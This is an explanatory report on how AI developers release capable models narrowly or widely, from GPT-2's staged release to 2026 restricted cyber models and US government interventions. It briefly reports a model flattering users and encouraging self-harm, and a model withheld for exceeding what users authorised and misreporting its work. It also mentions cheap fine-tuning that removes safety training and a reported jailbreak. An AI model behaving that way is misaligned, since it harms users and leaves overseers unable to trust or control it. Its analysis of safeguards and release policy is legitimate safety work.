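# Staged versus broad release of capable AI models and how release breadth affects risk

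## What does it mean to release an AI model narrowly or widely?

The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well. The developer, meaning the company or laboratory that trained the model, then decides what to do with the file. It can keep the model in-house, sell access to it over the internet, share it with a few partners, or post the file for anyone to download. "Release" usually refers to any of these options except the first, and the word covers at least four separate decisions.

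How widely a model is released depends on four decisions by the developer. The first is who gets access, which can be a dozen research partners, paying customers or the whole public. The second is which capabilities they get, since a developer can, for example, switch off web browsing or train the model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens. The third is whether to offer the model as a hosted service, where the model's weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests to those servers, or to release the weights openly, so that anyone may download, run and modify the model. The fourth is timing, since the developer can change the other three decisions over time.

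These decisions vary independently. A hosted chatbot can have millions of users who all run into the same refusals. Open weights let people change the model however they like, but only if they have the hardware to run it, which few people do for the largest models. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University study (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), treats openness as a matter of degree, since an openly licensed system can stay out of reach for most people if they lack the computing power and expertise to use it.

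Release breadth describes how many people and organisations can use a model, how much of its capability they can use, and how freely they can change it. A broad release makes the model available to the general public, either as a hosted service or as open weights. A staged release starts with few users, or with a weaker version, and widens in steps. Some developers also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the developer blocks for everyone else.

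### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of access. The levels and examples below come from that paper.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen | Nothing has gone out |
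| Gradual or staged | Successive versions, or widening access | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Depends on the form of each stage |
| Hosted | A web page or app for typing requests | Midjourney | All access |
| Cloud or API | An interface through which other software sends requests | OpenAI's GPT-3 | All access, or single accounts and functions |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | Nothing that users have already copied |
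| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM | Nothing that users have already copied |

Staged release differs from the other levels because it describes a change over time, and it can pass through any of them. Solaiman also treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Gating works poorly for downloads because researchers pass files to colleagues without the developer knowing, though Solaiman still considers it a useful barrier. The levels further down the table make outside research and auditing easier, but they also make misuse harder to control. Those near the top leave the decisions, and the power that comes with them, to a few rich companies.

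The biggest jump in the table is between API access and downloadable weights, and *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why. A model is both information that people can copy and inspect and a tool they can use. Structured access means letting people use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. This requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. For example, a developer worried about amateur medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and reject those who want to diagnose people. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from bypassing the use controls, for instance by retraining the model until it no longer refuses requests. The obvious ones are withholding the weights and training code and guarding the servers against theft.

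Shevlane thinks that publishing most of the information about a model and holding back only the dangerous part rarely works. One example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text from the model as published, but anyone who found replacement code online could use it in full.

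Much of what these models do is dual-use, meaning it serves both protection and attack. Finding flaws in software is the standard example, because the same skill helps a company patch its product and an intruder break into it. Shevlane adds that even a system built only for beneficial ends is dual-use in another sense, since someone can modify it for harmful ones. Developers respond with safeguards, which include refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. Google's Vision service, for instance, recognises only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and Google limits which customers may use the feature.

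A developer has more control over a model's safeguards when it hosts the weights than when others can download them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. By contrast, OpenAI could not fully withdraw its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million monthly downloads at the time of the paper. It could stop distributing the file, but copies already downloaded would still work. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, say that with each downloaded copy a developer loses the ability to monitor use, limit its rate, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate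 abuse or discontinue the model.

Withdrawing a hosted model also has limits, because closing an account does not retrieve the code or text its owner has already taken. Still, a developer can release a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot undo that release, so waiting has some value in itself.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

The term "staged release" entered the AI debate with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It wrote strikingly coherent paragraphs for 2019, but OpenAI reported that it produced reasonable samples only about half the time on familiar subjects and occasionally made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

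OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was withholding the full model because people could use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. The company published a much smaller version, but not the large model's weights, the training data or the training code. It described the decision as an experiment that might be wrong, and it conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model and publish it themselves. It aimed only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to allow more time for discussion.

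The February statement promised only a further public discussion in six months, not a sequence of releases. OpenAI adopted the label "staged release" in May, so it developed the plan partly as it went. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the timeline. OpenAI released the version with 124 million parameters in February. In May it released the 355-million version, along with a dataset of outputs from all four sizes so that others could build detectors. The 774-million version followed in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. (Earlier OpenAI posts counted the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million.) OpenAI released the model weights openly at every stage.

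Between the stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with four institutions. Cornell studied whether readers believed the output, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the models, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect generated text. The standard contract barred commercial use, called for an update every four weeks, and gave OpenAI 30 days to review a manuscript. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

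In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of readers in one group of a Cornell test judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Middlebury researchers fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on extremist texts and got consistent propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's best detector identified about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a working system would need 99.9% or better.

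Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found no large-scale misuse of GPT-2 and no clear sharing of malicious code. People on the forums did discuss misusing the model, mostly after the press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May. Those involved showed little technical understanding, though a few announced plans. The researchers acknowledged that their method could not detect well-resourced groups such as state agencies, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

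By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, at Brown University, published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. Their model was a substitute for GPT-2, meaning another way to get a comparable capability. Withholding a model prevents less harm when substitutes exist, so the harm that counts against a release is its marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with the substitutes.

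OpenAI reasoned this way at the last stage of GPT-2's release. In a Cornell survey, people scored the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. Because the 774-million model was already public, the full release would add 0.19 points, and OpenAI said this small increment made it more inclined to go ahead. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but OpenAI had partly created the baseline through its own earlier releases. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million model released in May. When each stage releases open weights, the developer judges the next model against the one it has already released, so a series of small increments can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted in a single release.

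François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, called the decision fear-mongering publicity, and VentureBeat noted that outsiders could not fully verify or replicate the results. *The Gradient*, an online AI magazine, published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* asked for the weights, and *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers had to reckon with the misuse of what they published. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, set out to argue for release because that side had received little thoughtful input.

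Cohen's objection had the most technical substance. He told MIT Technology Review, for *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), that withholding the model slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output. OpenAI's experiments partly support this. Detectors trained on a large model's text also caught small models' text, but detectors trained on small models' text did worse against large models. Defenders therefore needed the withheld model's outputs, but OpenAI had published a large sample of those in May without releasing the weights.

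Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told the same magazine that staging had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, more or less agreed about the precedent. He said the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and somebody had to produce them if none existed. By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to complete the test case.

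It is impossible to tell from the nine months of staged release whether staging prevented any harm. Solaiman and colleagues expected it to affect mainly attackers with low or middling skill, but these turned out to have neither the ability nor serious plans to misuse the model. Better-resourced groups could have trained their own model where monitors would not have seen it. The fact that there was little recorded misuse is equally consistent with a policy that worked and a model that was not very dangerous. OpenAI did learn about detection, credibility and fine-tuning, mostly from partners who had the large versions before the public did.

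### From larger models to wider circles

OpenAI released GPT-3 differently in 2020, keeping the weights and giving approved users access through an API. The term "staged release" remained in use, but its meaning changed. OpenAI had released GPT-2 to everyone from the first day, in progressively larger versions. A hosted model may exist at full strength from the start, with later stages giving more users access or adding functions such as fine-tuning. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, began as a hosted product and gained API access seven months later. Anthropic's 2026 release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but not the public, was staged in this newer sense.

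The newer sense of "staged" is looser, because a developer of a hosted model can apply it to almost any gradual rollout, whereas each of GPT-2's stages had a specific model size and release date. Staging a hosted model is also safer in one respect, because a developer who dislikes what happens at one stage can restrict access again.

A narrow first release makes the choice of early users matter much more, since for a time they are the only people outside the company who can use or examine the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make that choice instead of the developer. One concern was that auditors who depend on the company for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results. A board that controlled access would reduce that pressure.

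### A hosted stage before open weights

The two senses can also combine. A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can host the model first, watch how people use it, fix or strengthen its safeguards, and only then decide whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues list such staged deployment among five families of technical safeguards for open-weight models, because it lets developers notice unexpected uses while they can still change the plan. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes "structured access or staged release" among its baseline risk-reduction controls for developers of the largest models to use as appropriate.

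Stability AI took this approach in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, opening a hosted version and planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch. Solaiman, who reports the case, estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A hosted stage allows time for that research only if the developer can keep the weights secure throughout.

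Even with better security, months without incident on a hosted service are rather weak evidence about the versions that will circulate without safeguards after the weights are released, because people use the hosted model with its safeguards on. Users who have the weights can easily disable filters that sit outside the model, and fine-tuning can remove the refusals trained into it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

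A developer can narrow the gap by fine-tuning its own model for harmful purposes during the hosted stage and measuring what it can then do. Casper and colleagues call such tests model tampering evaluations and consider them necessary for judging the risks of open weights. In an early example, Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist material while OpenAI was still deciding whether to publish the largest version.

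## How have developers released their most capable models in 2026?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted at least one of their strongest models in 2026, mainly because the models had become very good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. All three kept the models on hosted services, so they could still change the terms of access later. They differed in how long the public had to wait and what it eventually got. In April, Anthropic offered no public version of its restricted model, but by November it was releasing a public and a restricted version of the same model on the same day.

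In most of the cases below, "the public" means paying customers.

| Model | Date in 2026 | First users | What the public got | Route to wider or fuller access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April | About 50 organisations, about 200 from June | Nothing | Safeguards against cyber misuse |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June | Fable: the public; Mythos: a few partners | Fable, with limits on cyber and biology | Vetting of organisations |
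| GPT-5.6-Cyber (OpenAI) | August | Approved security teams | The general model it came from, with filters | Approval for the top access tier |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | A limited set of organisations | Astra with standard safeguards | Approval for the top access tier |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | September | Vetted cyber defenders | Nothing for 13 days, then Argon with cyber guardrails | Stronger safeguards and testers' feedback |
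| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | November | Selected top-tier customers | Nothing | Gradual extension within the top tier |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | The public | The model with standard safeguards | Approval for the top access tier |

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April without putting it on sale. The model's skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (flaws that let an intruder into a system) came from general training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, not from training on security tasks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports the results that worried Anthropic. On CyberGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, then two months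 old.

In a month of testing, the model also reported thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers and other code. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and could let an attacker crash any machine running it that answered an ordinary network connection. The model also chained several Linux bugs together to take full control of the system.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had not yet reported how many of the thousands of findings had proved real. The OpenBSD and Linux flaws are better evidence, since both now have patches. The lack of fixes for 99% of the reported vulnerabilities is a better reason to withhold the model than a 16.5-point gain on a benchmark, because anyone else with the model could probably have found many of those vulnerabilities again.

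Anthropic therefore offered the model first to organisations that could fix the code. Its consortium, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and more than 40 others. Members were to scan the software they controlled and patch it before this model, or a similar one, became widely available. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to organisations that maintain open-source software. It also promised to share the project's findings, but announced no plans for a commercial release.

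The DeepLearning.AI article compares the release of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and finds elements of a publicity stunt, though it says the caution may be justified. The comparison is fair about the publicity. But OpenAI was worried about misuse that it later looked for and mostly did not find, whereas Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in software that runs much of the internet.

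On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), many of them came from industries that the first group had covered poorly, such as power, water, healthcare and communications, and many were vendors whose code other organisations rely on. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

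Anthropic also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so 200 seems a very small start. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Anthropic would need safeguards robust enough to stop misuse of its own model's cyber abilities before releasing that model generally. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed such safeguards.

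### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic presumably did not build and test new safeguards in one week, so they must have been nearly ready on 2 June, when it wrote that it had yet to develop them.

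A more charitable reading is that Anthropic released Fable 5 once its safeguards were strong enough and let legitimate users put up with false alarms for a while. Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, meaning that they stop attackers without blocking legitimate work. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the model's initial guardrails conservative, and Anthropic later made them more precise. It first revised the biology safeguards to reduce false alarms. By November, according to Webtekno's *Anthropic, Yeni Claude Fable 5.2 ve Mythos 5.2 Modellerini Tanıttı*, the filters on Fable 5.2 triggered about 55% less often than those on the previous version.

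Claude Mythos 5 used the same base model as Fable 5, but Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners, with some restrictions removed in areas such as cybersecurity. The company kept this arrangement for later versions, although a US export-control directive temporarily interrupted access to both models. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together on 9 November, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*.

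The safeguards on Fable 5.2 often pass a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that in most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions go to Claude Opus 5. Customers who connect their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. The marginal risk of a dangerous question should be small when the filter catches it, but if the filter misses it, the user gets an answer from Fable 5.2.

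The restrictions on Fable 5.2, the public version, have little effect on scientific research but limit security work much more. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks for AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered. In security work, Fable 5.2 blocks most cybersecurity tasks, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same price for both versions.

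Anthropic's own scores also show that the cybersecurity ability it had reserved for vetted organisations quickly reached its ordinary products. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale and which Anthropic recommends for everyday use, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model from September, scored 78.3%. Opus 5.5 also led on a second cybersecurity test, by 67.6% to 61.7%. Only the safeguards kept ordinary customers from using this ability.

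### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* programme had three tiers. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders could use it with more precise ones, and a smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attacks on their own systems. On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised access under Daybreak, its suite of security products, with a lower tier (Daybreak Blue) and a higher one (Daybreak Red).

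GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model at the time, had two safeguards. A screening system blocked suspicious requests, and OpenAI had trained the model itself to refuse some requests. Daybreak Blue removed the screening system but kept the trained refusals. For Daybreak Red, OpenAI trained a separate version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less and to do better at specialised attack techniques.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% under Daybreak Red. One example request was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. The general model refused it with and without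 the screening system, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it.

OpenAI chose these requests from the most aggressive end of security work, so Blue's very poor results don't measure its usefulness for the more common jobs it is meant for, such as reviewing code, studying malware and checking that a patch works. The screening system sometimes blocked legitimate users doing those jobs. The figures do show that removing an outside filter achieves little when a model has also learned to refuse.

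GPT-5.6-Cyber was not consistently more skilled than GPT-5.6 Sol, so Red customers mainly gained a model that would do the work they asked for. It was better than Sol at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but worse on a test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributed the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploitation test, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue did best at the standard length.

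### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had delayed its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because it reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. In September, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and said in its launch announcement that paying ChatGPT subscribers and API customers would get access within days.

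Astra's public version has standard safeguards, and Daybreak Blue does little to change them. According to OpenAI's help pages from late November, Blue still reduces refusals on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but on Astra it does so only inside an organisation that OpenAI has also approved for Red. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, a user needs Red to get fewer refusals. Defenders therefore have to pass a stricter check to get fewer refusals from OpenAI's stronger models.

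OpenAI held back the version in between, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. According to Bloomberg (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model kept to what users had authorised and with how it reported on its work. A trusted-access programme does little about this problem, because a model can exceed its instructions even when the user is honest. OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra to establish stronger safeguards, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, in November.

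GPT-6 Cyber, also from November, had the narrowest release of OpenAI's models. Before the launch, the company's researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. NDTV reported that a small group of Daybreak Red customers would get the model first and that OpenAI planned to extend it to all approved Red customers over the following weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened its older restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to every Red customer.

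By 1 December, OpenAI was also offering GPT-6 Cyber to eligible Red customers through Amazon's cloud service and had announced a successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber. Customers approved for Red still needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google began its restricted releases with smaller models. On 21 July it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither selection criteria nor a date for general release. In September Google set up the Fairwind Program around a successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with more than 650 partners. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, said the first places would go to governments, operators of critical infrastructure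 and makers of widely used technology. Flynn described the early access as an adaptation window in which defenders could harden their systems.

Google then used the programme for its flagship, Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September it gave the model to a set of Fairwind defenders, and it let them and its own internal teams use a version without cyber guardrails. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four protections that Google wanted to strengthen before releasing the model to everyone else: defences against misuse, defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads), monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and hardening of the sealed environments in which the model runs. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) adds that Google was still adjusting the guardrails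 with feedback from early testers and was taking part in a voluntary US government process for pre-release access.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to developers, businesses and paying subscribers on 13 October, after a 13-day wait. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* reported that Google would also open Fairwind to hundreds more partners. Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds Gemini 4 Argon To AI Mode* reported that subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan, whom the first announcement had not mentioned, got the model at the same time.

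Thirteen days might be enough to tune a filter, but it is a very short head start for defenders such as hospitals and power companies, which have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and install it. The Fairwind partners still kept a considerable advantage after 13 October, because the public version of Argon has kept its cyber guardrails. Glasswing's members had about two months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5, while Anthropic's two November models had no waiting period between them. In each case, the lasting restriction was on what the public may do with the model.

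### How vetting works

OpenAI asks applicants what their organisation does, what defensive work they plan to do and which account they will use. It then considers their identity, the risks and how much they could strengthen security more widely. Adults can apply to Blue as individuals, but only businesses can apply to Red. A commercial contract does not guarantee a place in either. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Each company chooses its own users, a power that the 2021 proposal for a neutral release board would have taken from developers.

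After OpenAI approves access, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and the user must then turn it on for the request. Otherwise, the model applies its standard refusals. GPT-6 Cyber also accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a physical security key. These checks address the risk that someone steals an honest customer's account, which vetting cannot address.

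Google requires phishing-resistant login methods. Its partners may give access only to their internal security, incident-response and penetration-testing teams, and must track what those employees do. Both Google and OpenAI prohibit customers from reselling or sharing access.

To help detect misuse, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days by default. Some companies refuse to let a supplier keep their data, so Anthropic is introducing a system that runs automated safety checks on records held in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some vetted security customers who were already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's least restricted model.

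Some organisations can also use these capabilities without individual vetting. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a partner scheme through which approved security companies, such as Cloudflare and Cisco, can build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their own products. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without verification through Claude Security, a tool that scans their code for flaws. Many more organisations can benefit this way, but they get the results of a particular tool instead of free use of the model.

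### Capability thresholds

Most large developers have a written policy that connects a model's abilities to the precautions they take. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve policies define capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment. (The survey covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.)

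OpenAI's policy has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI then promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a meaningful risk of a threat with no ready precedent. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. Google's equivalents are its Critical Capability Levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions.

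How widely OpenAI released a model in 2026 depended on which refusals and filters remained on it, rather than on whether the company rated it High or Critical. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as High, but sold Sol to the public and limited Cyber to Red customers. It rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, but released Astra to the public with standard safeguards and GPT-6 Cyber only to a select few. Reaching a threshold can delay a launch, as it did with Astra, and obliges the company to add safeguards, but the company decides which safeguards are sufficient.

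Trusted access is one way to meet that obligation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists Fairwind as a safety mitigation alongside training, filters and monitoring after launch. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the 217-page report in *Gemini 4 Argon* and found that Google could not rule out that Argon had reached various thresholds. He also complained that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant. Outsiders who can't interpret the scores can see that Google tested the model and added safeguards, but they can hardly judge whether 13 days of restricted access was long enough.

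The thresholds also don't cover some reasons for holding a model back. The version of OpenAI's policy that METR surveyed tracked risks from biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and self-improving AI. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably keep to what users had authorised, which is not on that list.

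## How do governments influence who gets access?

No federal law gives US officials a general power to approve AI models before release. In 2026, officials still influenced who could use several of the strongest models, sometimes by legal order but more often by request.

The mildest option is for officials to ask a company to delay a release or exclude some customers, which the company may refuse to do. Officials can also test a model before its release to learn about its risks, but testing doesn't stop the release. Export controls are much stronger, because a company needs a government licence to supply controlled technology to foreigners and faces penalties if it does so without one. Lawmakers can also set conditions for release, such as publishing a risk assessment. After release, a regulator may be able to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, as the European Commission can.

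A government can also compel companies to hand over information. FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* describes how the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on defence supplies, to make companies with large models share their safety measures. This power makes voluntary requests harder to refuse, since officials could issue an order instead.

| Date in 2026 | What happened in the US | Legal force for developers |
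|---|---|---|
| Late April | White House objects to wider access to Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on early testing | None (it binds only federal agencies) |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires a licence for foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts some users of Mythos 5 | Binding terms |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request | None |
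| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | Ends the binding restriction |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases Sol to the public | None |
| August | White House finalises a testing framework but does not publish it | Voluntary |
| 29 September | Six companies sign a safety accord | None |
| 3 December | The White House and the companies set deadlines for the accord | None |

### The objection to wider Mythos access

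In April, Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, bringing the total to about 120. Administration officials told the company they opposed this, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*. They worried about security, and some also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve the added organisations without slowing the government's own use.

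The security worry had some basis. A few unauthorised users in a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026). The worry about computing power was different, because the government was acting as a customer that wanted to protect its own access. But it wasn't obviously ready to use that access. In June, agency technology leaders said they had no clear White House direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*).

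Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April. So the objection delayed the expansion by about five weeks at most.

### The June executive order

Trump signed his order on advanced AI the same day. The White House had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review period.

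The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber abilities. It gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under that framework, a developer could ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

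The order places the 30 days before release to *other trusted partners*, which in a staged release comes earlier than public release, the point news reports often give. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then gave defenders two months, roughly the gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, the public would wait three months. The order also gives officials a part in choosing the first users, which affects the breadth of a release more than the 30 days do.

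The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order voluntary in form, but describes the classified benchmarks and the review window as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before deployment. According to another legal commentary on Mondaq, participation is likely to be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks reputational damage and closer national security scrutiny.

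Some other provisions of the order would widen access. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches.

### The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

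Ten days later, on 12 June, the administration took a much stronger measure. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which had released Fable 5 three days earlier, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In the letter, he threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

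The requirement covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. It did not prohibit Americans from using either model, but Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic could do this only because it hosted the models.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), released that evening, Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. If this account is accurate, the marginal risk was close to zero.

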